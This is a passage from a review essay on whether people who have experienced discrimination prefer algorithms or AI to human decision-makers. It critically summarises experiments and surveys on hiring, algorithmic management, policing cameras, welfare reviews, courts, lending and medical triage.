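This supports the idea that experiencing discrimination matters more than belonging to a disadvantaged group, but with a large qualification. In both samples, people who were not white reported almost exactly as much discrimination as white people, so ethnicity was a poor proxy for experiencing it. Women reported somewhat more than men in the American sample but not in the British one. The researchers also combined everyone who was not white into one category, and the samples included only about 25 Black Americans and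 41 Black Britons, so a distinctive reaction among Black applicants could have gone unnoticed.

*Better the Devil You Don't Know* (Fleiß, Kubicek and Thalmann, 2024) found the same link in a larger study, which surveyed a random sample of 1,335 people registered as unemployed with Austria's public employment service. The more discrimination people perceived in their everyday lives, the more positively they evaluated AI decisions in recruiting. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was a quirk of online survey panels, whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology.

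Race may still matter in combination with other factors. In the master's thesis *Applicant Reactions to Artificial Intelligence Selection Systems*, Bedemariam (2022) found that the effect of AI on general fairness ratings depended jointly on the applicant's race and whether the applicant got the job. Most studies in this field collect ratings before anyone knows the result, so they would miss this pattern.

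The link between experiencing discrimination and preferring AI could also have other causes. Someone who has done badly in interviews, for example, may both report more discrimination and have less to lose from a new kind of evaluator. *AI or human?*, a registered experiment, comes closer to separating these explanations. Its applicants choose between an AI and a human evaluator, some of them in conditions that involve discrimination, and report the discrimination they have faced in hiring and daily life.

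### Algorithms as managers

Research on people who already have a job has found similar results. Algorithmic management means using software for part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks or giving feedback. It is best known from platforms like Uber, but conventional employers are adopting it too. *Justice Evaluations of Algorithmic Management* (Moritz and Wehner, 2026) tested reactions to it in three online experiments. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version in Moritz's dissertation, *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (2025).

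In the first experiment, 82 Germans imagined an annual performance review in which either a manager or an algorithmic system gave them feedback. They reported whether a supervisor had ever discriminated against them, and rated the information they received, the respect they were shown and the fairness of the procedure. The algorithm got much lower ratings than the manager on all three. For fairness of the procedure, the average gap was about 2.5 points on a 7-point scale.

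Past discrimination by a supervisor narrowed but did not close the gap between ratings of the manager and the algorithm on information and procedure. The reduction for respect fell just short of statistical significance. The coefficients imply that someone who had experienced a lot of discrimination would still rate the algorithm's procedure about 1.7 points below the manager's, compared with about 3.4 points for someone who had experienced little. These participants were further from preferring an algorithm than those in the interview experiments, perhaps because a performance review usually involves a conversation and a chance for employees to explain themselves.

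In the second experiment, Moritz and Wehner gave the same scenarios to 83 German gig workers, who deal with algorithmic management in their jobs, and asked whether such a system had ever discriminated against them. They expected workers who said yes to react worse to the algorithm, but found no such effect. The difference between the two experiments' results could be due to chance, because the small samples make both estimates uncertain, and the experiments also recruited different kinds of worker. The results therefore don't show that discrimination by humans changes people's views while discrimination by algorithms does not.

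The third experiment made a more direct comparison, with 216 working Americans. All imagined receiving tasks and feedback from a manager or an algorithmic system. Some also read about a report that revealed a pattern of bias. Employees from certain demographic groups got the more prestigious assignments, while the participant, despite an excellent record, kept getting fewer challenging assignments.

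Reading the report of the bias lowered ratings of the manager's procedure by 1.73 points, but ratings of the algorithm's by only about 0.2. Participants rated the manager's procedure 0.92 points fairer than the algorithm's without the report, but about 0.6 points less fair with it. This is the clearest case in these experiments of an algorithm being rated fairer than a human, and it occurred when both treated people equally badly.

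Participants' written comments suggest a reason. They tended to regard a manager's discrimination as personal and often deliberate, and an algorithm's as a result of biased data. One wrote: "A human can have a bias against you. An algorithm is just data." Someone who thinks this way may forgive an algorithm for treatment they would resent from a manager, even though losing assignments damages their career just as much. Other participants worried that nobody could see how the system worked, or that it would ignore individual circumstances.

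### Choosing who evaluates performance

In two experiments reported in the working paper *Employee Preferences for Human-driven versus Artificial Intelligence-driven Performance Evaluation Systems*, Bol, Brown and LaViers (2021) asked participants to imagine working for a company and say whether they would prefer an AI-driven or a human-driven evaluation of their performance. The experiments above asked for ratings of only one decision-maker. The hypothetical AI system could take in many kinds of data, such as customers' comments, and adjust for circumstances outside the employee's control.

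In both experiments, people who felt they had faced discrimination at work leaned more towards AI than people who did not, which Bol and colleagues call a relatively stronger preference. This difference does not show that a majority preferred AI.

The second experiment also varied whether participants imagined working remotely or sharing an office with their manager. Past discrimination had a larger effect on preferences when they imagined working remotely. Bol and colleagues had predicted this from the theory that prejudice is stronger between groups that have little contact. A manager who never meets an employee has fewer chances to replace a stereotype with knowledge of the person. If participants reasoned this way, the result resembles a conditional shift. But the experiment varied the workplace, not the manager's group, so participants may have had other reasons, such as expecting a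 distant manager to know less about their work.

In the same research, employees in the shared office who scored higher on a test of social intelligence preferred human evaluation more strongly, presumably because they expected to make a good impression. When employees worked remotely, social intelligence made no significant difference to this preference. So an objective evaluator can appeal to people who expect a manager's personal judgment to count against them, but put off those who expect to benefit from it.

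### Race and hiring in opinion surveys

In December 2022, the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults about AI at work, and 64% of the Black respondents called racial bias in hiring a major problem, McKnight's Senior Living reports. Among all adults, 79% saw it as a problem of some size, according to Tech Brew's *Survey finds most Americans say no to use of AI in hiring process* (2023). Among those who saw a problem, 53% thought it would get better if employers used AI more, 13% thought it would get worse and 32% thought it would stay about the same.

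The 53% is a share of the 79% who see a problem, so it represents about 42% of all adults. News reports sometimes wrongly describe it as a majority of Americans.

Among adults who see racial bias as a problem, Black respondents were less likely than others to think AI would help. Capital B, a news outlet that covers Black communities, reports that 47% of Black adults thought so, compared with 54% of both white and Hispanic adults and 64% of Asian adults. One in five of these Black adults expected AI to make things worse, compared with about one in ten in other groups, according to Fortune (2023). Even so, more than twice as many of these Black adults expected improvement as expected harm. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of AI in hiring* (2023) describes both the hope and the greater scepticism.

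Black adults saw more human bias but were not the most optimistic group, which suggests that seeing bias is not enough to make people favour AI. A likely explanation, raised in the first section, is that people who expect bias from an institution also expect it from its software. A worldwide survey by Lloyd's Register Foundation offers some indirect support. Among internet users, 54% of those who had experienced two or more forms of discrimination were very worried about someone stealing their personal information online, compared with 42% of those who had experienced none.

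This explanation seems to conflict with the interview experiments, in which people who had faced discrimination rated the algorithm no worse than others did. Two differences between the studies could account for the conflict. Pew's published comparison is between racial groups, while the experiments compared people by their experience of any kind of discrimination. Pew also asked about racial bias across society, while the experiments asked people to rate a process they had just been through. To settle this, researchers would need to measure experience of discrimination in a large sample of Black job seekers.

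People can also believe that AI would reduce bias without wanting it to evaluate them. In the same survey, 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and around two-thirds would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help decide whom to hire. A Pew researcher told Fortune that their most common reason was that AI would lack the human touch and miss things like personality. In terms of the earlier sum, many people seem to accept that dA could be lower than dH but still place a high value on v.

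Pew's fieldwork took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so few respondents can have had much experience with language models. A newer poll is related but is about regulation. In May 2026, The Leadership Conference, a coalition of US civil rights organisations, surveyed 1,000 adults, with extra samples of 100 people from each of four minority groups. Overall, 75% supported making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. Support was 81% among Black adults, 75% among white adults, 69% among Latino adults and 63% among Asian American adults.

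The poll included too few Black adults for the six-point gap with white adults to be good evidence of a real difference, but the gap in strong support (62% to 50%) is stronger evidence. Nearly equal shares of Black and white adults (69% and 67%) supported a second proposal, which would require AI systems to be tested for racial and gender bias before employers, landlords and lenders use them. Support differed more by party than by race on both questions, with 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans favouring mandatory testing.

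The poll shows strong demand for safeguards in every group, but it doesn't show whether anyone would prefer a human to AI. Someone can want strict testing because they fear AI, or because they hope to benefit from it once it is safe. The second motive appears to be common, since 81% of people who expected AI to help them wanted companies to prove that it doesn't discriminate, compared with 73% of those who expected it to harm them. The poll therefore neither confirms nor updates Pew's finding about Black Americans' scepticism.

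### How the order of questions changes the answers

People's answers to survey questions about AI depend partly on which questions come first. In the experiment by Stoeckel and colleagues described earlier, thinking about human recruiters first made respondents less concerned about discrimination by AI, while thinking about AI first made them more concerned about human recruiters. The respondents came from YouGov's online panels in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, according to the University of Exeter.

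To see how this affects a survey, suppose that 50% of people worry about discrimination by AI when nobody has mentioned human recruiters, that 40% worry about discrimination by human recruiters when nobody has mentioned AI, and that each order effect changes the result by four percentage points.

| Order of questions | Worried about AI | Worried about humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
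| Humans first | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
| First answers only | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

In one survey, 50% of people would say they were worried about AI, and in another 46% would, although their underlying opinions were the same. Researchers often deal with such problems by randomising the question order and averaging the answers. This makes the averages depend less on question order, but here the gap stays at six points because both orders make AI look better relative to humans. The ten-point gap would appear only in people's answers to the first question they see.

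The two gaps may apply to different situations. The six-point gap may better predict the choice of a candidate who must pick between an AI and a human evaluator, because she will compare them. But a candidate who is simply told that an AI will assess her might never think about the alternative, so the ten-point gap may be a better guide to how she feels.

The real effects could be smaller than four percentage points, because a shift of about two points would be statistically significant in a sample of this size. The university's accounts give the direction of the effects but not their size, and do not compare respondents from disadvantaged groups with others.

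Pew's question about AI and racial bias resembles the "humans first" order, because Pew asked it only of people who had already called bias in hiring a problem. If Pew had asked about AI alone, fewer than 53% might have expected it to help. This objection is weaker for the comparison between racial groups, since everyone who answered had made the same judgment about bias. Asking about human bias first would distort that comparison only if it affected some groups more than others, which is possible if Black respondents were already thinking about human bias before the survey raised it.

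In the digital-interview experiments, by contrast, each participant read about only one evaluator, so nothing prompted those assigned to the algorithm to compare it with a human. If Koch-Bayram and colleagues had described both evaluators to each participant, people who had faced discrimination might have preferred the algorithm instead of being indifferent.

Stoeckel warns that governments or companies that want the public to accept AI could point to the failings of human officials, which is easier than showing that a particular system treats people fairly.

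## Black Americans choosing between officials and machines

Pew's survey asked Black Americans whether AI would reduce racial bias in hiring, but did not describe the human recruiter. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, showed respondents a photograph of the officials. In December 2019 they asked 116 Black and 278 white Americans whether a city should rely on police officers or a camera to catch drivers who run a red light. Most Black respondents preferred the camera when the officers were white, but fewer than half did when the officers were Black. Experiments on welfare applications and courts offer less support for the idea that Black Americans turn to machines to avoid biased officials.

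### A red-light camera or the police

Respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk read an invented local news story about a city deciding whether to station police at a dangerous intersection or install a camera there. Some saw a picture of two Black officers with the story, and the rest saw two white officers. Everyone then rated how fair each option was and how much they favoured it, and Miller and Keiser recorded whether each person rated the camera above the police.

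A red-light camera is simple automation, not AI in the usual sense. It applies a fixed rule to every car that crosses on red, and most people understand roughly how it works.

| Black respondents | Shown Black officers | Shown white officers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the camera | 43% | 59% |
| Rated the camera as fairer | 45% | 69% |
| Put the chance of a search among their two main reasons when judging fairness | 16% | 36% |

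These figures come from a French-language summary, Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*. The summary is slightly unclear about whether the second row covers fairness alone. White respondents gave similar answers whichever officers they saw.

The evidence for the fairness gap is stronger than the evidence for the preference gap. If about half of the Black respondents saw each photograph, chance alone would produce a fairness gap this wide less than one time in a hundred, but a 16-point preference gap about one time in twelve. Université Laval describes the preference gap as statistically significant, and it may be under a different test. The white sample was more than twice as large, so a 16-point shift among white respondents would probably have been detectable.

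This is a conditional shift, since about half of Black respondents preferred the camera when averaged over the two photographs.

The experiment can't show which photograph caused the shift. *Humans or Machines*, an early plan for the study, included a control group who would read the story without a picture, but the published version compared only the two photographs. Seeing white officers may have made Black respondents less favorable to the police, or seeing Black officers may have made them more favorable. The plan does show that the researchers expected a stronger effect among Black respondents before they had any data, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by searching for one.

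### Representative bureaucracy

Miller and Keiser based their experiment on the theory of representative bureaucracy, which holds that people view public services more favourably when officials share their background. In passive representation, a public workforce resembles the population it serves. Officials may then use their discretion to help people like themselves, which is called active representation. People may also trust an agency more simply because they can see officials like them in it, even if its decisions stay the same. This is symbolic representation, the only one of the three that researchers can test with a photograph.

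Symbolic representation can outweigh evidence about performance. Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, describe earlier research in which Black citizens rated a police department more highly when it had more Black officers, even if it also drew more misconduct complaints and performed worse.

A machine has no race, so it can't represent anyone in this sense. It should be at a disadvantage against an in-group official, but not against an out-group one. The theory doesn't imply that people will prefer the machine to an out-group official, because they may have other reasons to want a human. It also suggests why white respondents might not react to the photographs. People who are used to seeing officials like themselves may worry less when one agency's officials don't look like them.

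### Avoiding a police stop

Unlike an officer, the camera applies the same rule to everyone and sends a ticket without anyone stopping the car. Black respondents who favoured it may therefore have wanted to avoid the officer more than they wanted a machine to make the decision.

The answers about searches support this interpretation. Writing for a general audience in *Police Reform*, Keiser and Miller report that Black respondents who saw white officers were more likely to cite the risk of a search, including those who rated the camera as fairer. They argue that limiting physical contact with the police is an important part of the camera's appeal. But respondents gave their reasons after rating the two options, so some may have been explaining a choice they made on other grounds.

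In the sum from the first section, v (the value of having a human judge) could be negative for someone who fears a roadside search. She would then choose the camera even if she thought it just as likely as an officer to give her a ticket. Changing the officers' race could change v as well as dH, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Adding an option in which an officer watches a video feed and mails the tickets could separate them, since it would keep the human decision but remove the encounter.

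Keiser and Miller warn that some automated systems could give the police more power and increase physical contact with them. Support for a camera that replaces a traffic stop is therefore poor evidence of support for software that decides where to send patrols.

Mentioning police bias can also make cameras more popular with the general public. Ralph and colleagues surveyed 1,468 US adults, according to Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool*. Some respondents read a plain description of cameras that would mail tickets to drivers who speed or run red lights. Others read a message, reproduced in Streetsblog NYC's *Support for camera enforcement increases when put in racial justice context* (2022), that police pull over Black and Hispanic drivers more often in daylight, when officers can see a driver's race, but not after dark, and that stops occasionally lead to violence.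 Support for cameras was higher in the second group. Like the photographs, however, the message combined bias in deciding whom to stop with the danger of the stop itself.

Many people support traffic cameras for reasons unrelated to race. Even among the 8% of Ralph and colleagues' respondents who strongly approved of racial profiling, 61% supported cameras. In a later study, Rutgers Bloustein School's *Ralph, Johnson-Rodriguez Research ASE Perceptions* (2025), 65% of respondents thought their community should vote for automated speed enforcement, and a message about the dangers of speeding increased support. So it is not unusual by itself that 59% of Black respondents preferred a camera to white officers. The evidence that race mattered comes from comparing that figure with the 43%.

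Support for cameras also doesn't show whether they ticket fairly. The University of Sydney (2024) reports that on roads where half of all drivers are Black, Black drivers get about 54% of camera tickets and 70% of police stops. But ProPublica's *Chicago's Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* points to unequal results from the cameras themselves.

### Whether the race of the police changes behaviour

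If Black Americans expect worse treatment from white officers, they might drive differently around them. Alston and Owens (2023), in *Does Black and Blue Matter?*, tested this in 2021 with 663 Black and 832 white participants. Participants could not choose a camera or any other automated option, so the experiment provides evidence only about responses to human officers.

Participants imagined driving through a real but unnamed US city with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They earned three cents for each mile per hour they drove, but if they got a speeding ticket they lost that money and another 60 cents. The city and its police department were each either majority white or majority non-white. Black participants drove at about 46 miles per hour in every version. White participants averaged 49, and drove faster where the racial make-up of the police did not match that of the residents.

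In the second round, participants estimated their chances of getting a ticket at different speeds. Black participants expected a higher chance than white participants did at most speeds, but neither group's estimates varied much with the race of the police, except at the highest speeds. In a later driving round, participants could stay in the same city or move to one that differed only in the racial make-up of its police. They could learn the new department's make-up beforehand only if the computer happened to offer that information for sale and they bid enough for it, so most people were not knowingly choosing between Black and white officers.

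Black participants bid an average of 7.6 cents to learn the racial make-up of the police, compared with 4.6 cents for white participants. So Black participants cared more about the race of the police, even though it did not change how fast they drove.

A follow-up survey in 2023 helps explain this. Alston and Owens asked 423 Black and 696 white respondents to rate how likely different outcomes were if police stopped a driver of the respondent's own race for speeding, from 1 (definitely won't happen) to 5 (definitely will). For a stop in a mostly white city, Black respondents rated the chance of a car search at 3.40 with a white officer and 3.06 with a non-white one. White respondents rated it at 1.90 and 2.04, respectively. Black respondents expected better treatment from non-white officers, but still far worse than white respondents expected from any officer. Someone with those expectations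 has a reason to drive carefully whatever the officer's race. The same expectations may be why 43% of Miller and Keiser's Black respondents preferred the camera even to Black officers.

The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about stated preferences. Black Americans reported different expectations of white and non-white officers, but did not act differently when money was at stake. However, the amount of money was trivial and nobody could stop or search them, so the experiment may not have captured what they feared.

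### Choosing who reviews a welfare application

Gaozhao and Wright, with Mylah Gainey, tested whether the pattern extends to routine paperwork. In October 2020 they asked 970 Americans, also on Mechanical Turk, to imagine that a government office was checking their welfare application for eligibility and completeness. In a conjoint experiment, each person saw three pairs of reviewers and chose one from each pair. A reviewer was either a government employee, described by race, sex and years of training, or an algorithm, described only by years of training. The researchers did not explain how the algorithm worked.

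Respondents were 10.3 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer that was human than one that was an algorithm. The difference was 16.6 points among Black respondents and 11.6 points among white respondents. Taken alone, these figures suggest that Black Americans are more averse to algorithms than white Americans.

That conclusion would be premature, partly because the two groups differ by only five points. The standard error for the whole sample is 2.6 points, and estimates for smaller groups are less precise, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

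The 16.6 points probably show how much Black respondents preferred a Black woman, rather than an average human reviewer, to an algorithm. The published model appears to use a Black woman as its standard human reviewer and to measure men and other races against her. If so, a white or Hispanic woman would be less than 7 points ahead of the algorithm, because Black respondents favoured Black reviewers over other human reviewers by more than 10 points.

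A separate analysis of choices between a human and an algorithm fits this reading. Black respondents clearly preferred Black reviewers to the algorithm. Gaozhao and Wright had predicted that Black respondents would prefer the algorithm to reviewers who were not Black, but found no clear preference between the two.

The study found no clear preference, but it could have missed a moderate one in either direction, because only about 800 of the 5,820 reviewer profiles were algorithms and Black respondents saw only some of those. The finding that Black respondents favoured Black reviewers over other humans is more secure, because most of the profiles were human.

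Training mattered as well as race. Respondents were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer with five or six years of training than one with less than a year. Adding up the average effects suggests they would favor an algorithm with the most training over a human with the least by almost 20 points. It is unclear what respondents thought six years of training meant for an algorithm, but they seem to have treated it as a sign of quality.

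Respondents also thought human reviewers were more likely than algorithms to apply equity, and saw no difference in how consistently the two would apply rules. If people don't think an algorithm is fairer or more consistent than an official, replacing an in-group official with an out-group one may not be enough to make them prefer the algorithm.

### Why policing and paperwork might differ

In both experiments, Black respondents favoured the human less when the human wasn't Black. In the police experiment, this shift led a majority to prefer the camera, while in the welfare experiment it only removed a preference for the human reviewer. The results therefore differ mostly because of how much respondents wanted a human to begin with.

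Physical contact is probably the main reason. A welfare reviewer can wrongly reject an application, which may be a serious loss, but won't search the applicant or use force. Distrust of the police is also unusually strong. Alston and Owens cite a Gallup poll, taken after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, in which 56% of white respondents but only 18% of Black respondents were very confident that their local police would treat them respectfully.

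People may also want different things from an official's discretion in different situations. A driver at a red light mostly wants the officer to leave them alone. An applicant may hope that a sympathetic reviewer will overlook a missing form or explain how to fix it, and may expect this more from someone of the same race. Few people would expect that kind of help from an algorithm.

The machines also differed. People can easily picture what a red-light camera does, but an algorithm that judges eligibility could use almost any information in almost any way. Someone who suspects that it learned from biased officials' past decisions would expect more discrimination from it than from the camera, so dA would be higher.

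The experiments also used different methods. Miller and Keiser showed people a photograph and asked about two options, while Gaozhao and Wright listed race among several features, which may have drawn attention to training instead. To find out which difference matters, researchers would need to ask the same people about both settings in the same format.

A later study suggests that representation matters less in applications, at least where sex is concerned. In *The effect of human versus automated interaction on willingness to participate*, Miller, Song and Keiser (2023) asked people whether they would apply to a government programme through an official or an automated system. Whether the official shared their sex made no difference. Gaozhao and Wright similarly found that women compared a human reviewer with an algorithm in much the same way whether the reviewer was a man or a woman. In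 Pethig and Kroenung's job-application experiments, however, women leaned towards the algorithm when the human evaluator was a man.

Miller and colleagues did find that automation made people more willing to apply if their political views conflicted with the programme's goals. Such people may expect an official to be unsympathetic, or may be embarrassed to ask one for help. People might therefore want to avoid an official for reasons other than race and sex. The participants in these studies were members of the general public who imagined applying, so the results are not direct evidence about people who depend on benefits.

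### Judges who use AI for bail and sentencing

Studies mostly find that the general public prefers human judges to AI. *Algorithms in the court*, for example, cites earlier research in which people trusted human judges more than algorithms. Black Americans might still favour AI in court, because the stakes are high and courts have a long history of racial disparity. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) looked for racial differences by recruiting 1,800 Americans, with about equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white participants.

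Half the participants read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on their own expertise, combined it with advice from an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool. Participants rated the fairness of the process and of judges in general on four items, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 5. The table shows how much each group's score fell when the judge used AI instead of expertise alone.

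| Change in fairness score | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, AI as advice | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Bail, full reliance on AI | −0.39 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| Sentencing, AI as advice | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Sentencing, full reliance on AI | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.20 |

No group rated a judge who used AI as fairer than one who did not. Averaged over bail and sentencing, full reliance on AI lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.25 points in all three groups.

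The effect of AI on fairness ratings did not differ significantly between racial groups overall (p = 0.087), although the paper's abstract states that Black participants perceived more fairness in AI-augmented decisions than the other groups did. Black participants gave higher fairness ratings on average, but that average includes ratings of judges who used no AI. The same was true of ratings of judges' legitimacy. Higher ratings of judges in general do not show whether someone wants AI in court.

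The only significant racial difference in how AI affected fairness scores depended on the type of decision. Of the three groups, Black participants reacted most negatively to full reliance on AI for bail and least negatively to it for sentencing. Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may see AI in sentencing as a way to limit judges' discretion. That explanation fits the last row of the table but not the row above it, since Black participants rated a sentencing judge who took advice from AI lower than one who relied on it completely. Each average is based on about 100 people, so the pattern needs to be replicated before it can support a theory.

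Black participants rated judges about 0.2 points lower for taking advice from AI, while other groups' ratings barely changed. The overall racial difference was not significant, so this result is only suggestive. It resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that human review did less to close the fairness gap for Black liberals than for White participants. Keeping a human in charge may reassure people less if they distrust that human.

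*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that humans often override AI recommendations and raises the possibility that out-group bias causes some of the overrides. A Black defendant might therefore expect a judge with an AI adviser to follow its advice selectively.

Fine and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI in the justice system and how much they thought judges trusted it. The two answers were correlated in every group, but more strongly among Black participants. Among people who thought judges had very little trust in AI, Black participants trusted it less than comparable white participants did. Among those who thought judges trusted it a lot, Black participants trusted it more. The researchers suggest that endorsement by judges may be especially persuasive to Black Americans, but the survey can't rule out that people simply assume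 judges share their own opinion.

None of this directly tests whether Black Americans would choose AI to avoid a biased judge. The experiment did not vary the judge's race or ask anyone to choose between a judge and an AI. Even in the full-reliance version, a judge was still responsible for the decision. The experiment also gave participants few details about the AI tool, so they largely had to imagine it. A language model might raise different worries, since 2024 research cited by Fine and colleagues shows that such models can produce negative stereotypes about speakers of African American English.

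People's opinions of an algorithm may depend more on how it treats different groups than on their own race. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared reactions to four types of algorithm. The type had a large effect on people's ratings, while the respondent's racial group had no significant effect by itself. Racial groups reacted somewhat differently to the four types, but that effect was roughly a tenth the size of the effect of type.

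### What people want from a bail or loan decision

Fine and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the judge or the AI tool was, but Bansak and Paulson (2024) included this information in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*. In a conjoint experiment, about 9,000 Americans compared pairs of decision-makers for either pretrial release or bank loans. For pretrial release, respondents saw how many defendants committed a crime after each decision-maker mistakenly released them, and what share of white and of minority defendants each wrongly kept in jail. The loan version used defaults and wrongful refusals instead. Some respondents chose between a human and an algorithm, while others compared two humans or two algorithms.

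Respondents deciding between a human and an algorithm chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for pretrial release and 4.3 for loans. Better human performance can't explain this, because the performance figures for both came from the same ranges. But most people would choose the algorithm if the crime rate under it was at least 8 percentage points lower than under an otherwise identical judge.

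Respondents cared much less about equal error rates. For pretrial release, they valued closing a 20-point gap between the shares of white and minority defendants wrongly jailed about as much as cutting both shares by 3 points. This result may understate their concern, because they had to work out the gap from the two shares. When Bansak and Paulson asked directly, 26% of these respondents named fairness as their top priority, while 54% named a low crime rate.

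White and nonwhite respondents had broadly similar priorities. Both put the most weight on crime or loan defaults and the least on the gap in error rates. The extra weight on errors that harmed minorities was larger among nonwhite respondents. In the loan version, nonwhite respondents also paid somewhat more attention to wrongful refusals of minority applicants when judging an algorithm, and to loan defaults when judging a human.

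But two people who both want less crime and fewer wrongful detentions can still choose differently between a human and an algorithm, because they disagree about which is more likely to achieve those goals. About a third of respondents in the pretrial version believed that real-world algorithms are both fairer than humans and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Another 40% believed this of humans, and they chose the human 63% of the time. These beliefs predicted people's choices even though respondents were told how each decision-maker performed in the experiment.

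Combining everyone who is not white into one group could also hide a distinctive view among Black Americans. Party affiliation could partly explain a racial difference in support for algorithms, since Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be Democrats, and Democrats favoured the human judge by only 4.5 points, compared with 12.7 for Republicans. A future version of the experiment could isolate the role of expected bias by keeping the performance figures and also varying the race of the judge.

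## Patients from groups that receive worse care

Black and low-income patients are more likely than others to die of many diseases. Poor housing and limited access to care explain much of this, but doctors' decisions may contribute, since studies have found that American doctors sometimes under-diagnose and under-treat Black patients. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether reminding people of such inequalities makes them more willing to let an algorithm decide who gets care first. It did, most clearly among Black participants. But only one of the four studies made participants choose between an algorithm and a doctor, and in that study two-thirds of those from disadvantaged groups still chose the doctor.

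### Choosing a hospital during the pandemic

Participants imagined that they had severe shortness of breath and could go to either of two nearby hospitals, both short of equipment such as ventilators. At one hospital a human doctor decided which patients got priority, and at the other an "AI-based algorithm" did. The researchers did not explain how the algorithm worked. Before choosing, some participants in each sample, selected at random, read about an inequality in the pandemic's effects.

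| Study (2020) | Participants | Without the inequality text | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, May | 525 Black | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| US, May | 535 white | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Singapore, June | 416 students | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| US, June | 252 Black | 2.05 | 2.60 |
| US, June | 231 white | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| US, November | 414 Black, Latino or Indigenous | 21% | 33% |
| US, November | 446 white | 17% | 20% |

The first three studies measured preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor's hospital) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's), and the November study recorded the share of participants who chose the algorithm. In May and June, American participants read that Black people made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths, and that white doctors tend to under-diagnose Black patients. Participants in November read only that Black, Latino and Indigenous people were dying at three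 times the rate of white people.

These results show a shift towards the algorithm but not a majority preference for it. Even in May, when the shift was largest, Black participants reached only the middle of the scale. White participants moved less, and in the two later American studies their shift could be due to chance. However, the difference between the Black and white shifts was statistically significant only in May.

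Black and white participants who had not read about inequality gave almost the same answers. So the Black participants did not start out preferring the algorithm more than the white participants did, even though many presumably already knew about racial inequality in medicine.

There is much less evidence on lower-income people. The Singapore participants were undergraduates at an elite university who rated their own social standing on a ten-rung ladder. The inequality text affected students who rated themselves lower but not those who rated themselves higher. The lower group's ratings were about 4.8 out of 10, which does not indicate poverty. In the November study, Americans' self-rated standing made no significant difference to how they reacted.

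It is also unclear why the texts worked. The American texts in May and June mentioned biased doctors, so the shift among Black participants fits the idea that people use an algorithm to avoid bias. But the Singapore text described the spread of the virus among migrant workers in crowded dormitories, which a hospital algorithm could not solve. Participants may have been reacting to unfairness in general, or guessing what the researchers wanted.

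Bigman and colleagues suggest that inequality weakens doctors' authority. In the American study in June, the text lowered Black participants' belief that people should defer to doctors, from 3.34 to 3.05 on a 5-point scale. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.55-point shift towards the algorithm. A separate measure of trust in physicians did not explain the shift either.

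The shift among Black participants fell from 1.07 points in May to 0.55 in late June. Bigman and colleagues suggest that the protests after George Floyd's murder may have made everyone more aware of inequality, which would have reduced the text's effect. If so, Black participants who did not read the text should have favoured the algorithm more in late June than in May, but their average hardly changed. In the June and November American studies, the overall effect was not statistically significant when the researchers included participants they had originally excluded, such as those who failed attention checks.

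None of the texts mentioned that medical algorithms can be biased too. Bigman and colleagues accept that learning this might make people more averse to the algorithms.

### Choosing who makes a diagnosis

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, also told some people that doctors can be racially biased, but found no clear effect. Early in 2021 they surveyed 2,675 Americans, including extra Black, Latino, Asian and Native American respondents. Each imagined having symptoms of leukaemia or sleep apnoea, and a family doctor who offered a choice between a specialist and a clinic where a nurse would take blood and an AI system would do all the analysis. Insurance would cover only one of the two, and the patient would pay the same for either.

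In a sample weighted to match the US population, 47.1% chose the AI clinic and 52.9% chose the specialist. Support for AI was far higher than in the November 2020 hospital study, perhaps because diagnosis seems more technical than deciding whose life to save first.

The researchers randomly varied the disease and seven other details of the story. The table shows how four of them changed the odds of choosing the AI clinic. For example, an odds ratio of 1.48 would raise a 47% chance of choosing AI to 57%, and a ratio of 1.10 would raise it to 49%.

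| What respondents read | Odds ratio, everyone | Odds ratio, Black respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Studies show the AI is more accurate than specialists | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| A counsellor at the AI clinic will listen to the patient for 45 minutes | 1.27 | 1.45 |
| The family doctor recommends the AI clinic to all patients | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| Doctors can be racially biased, but developers tested the AI to prevent this | 1.10 | 1.17 |

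The first three messages had a significant effect on the whole sample, but the message about racial bias did not. None of the estimates for Black respondents is individually significant, because that group included only 479 people. The data are consistent with anything from a modest negative effect of the bias message to an odds ratio of about 1.7. Black patients may still care about bias, but the message clearly did not produce the kind of shift that Bigman and colleagues saw in May 2020.

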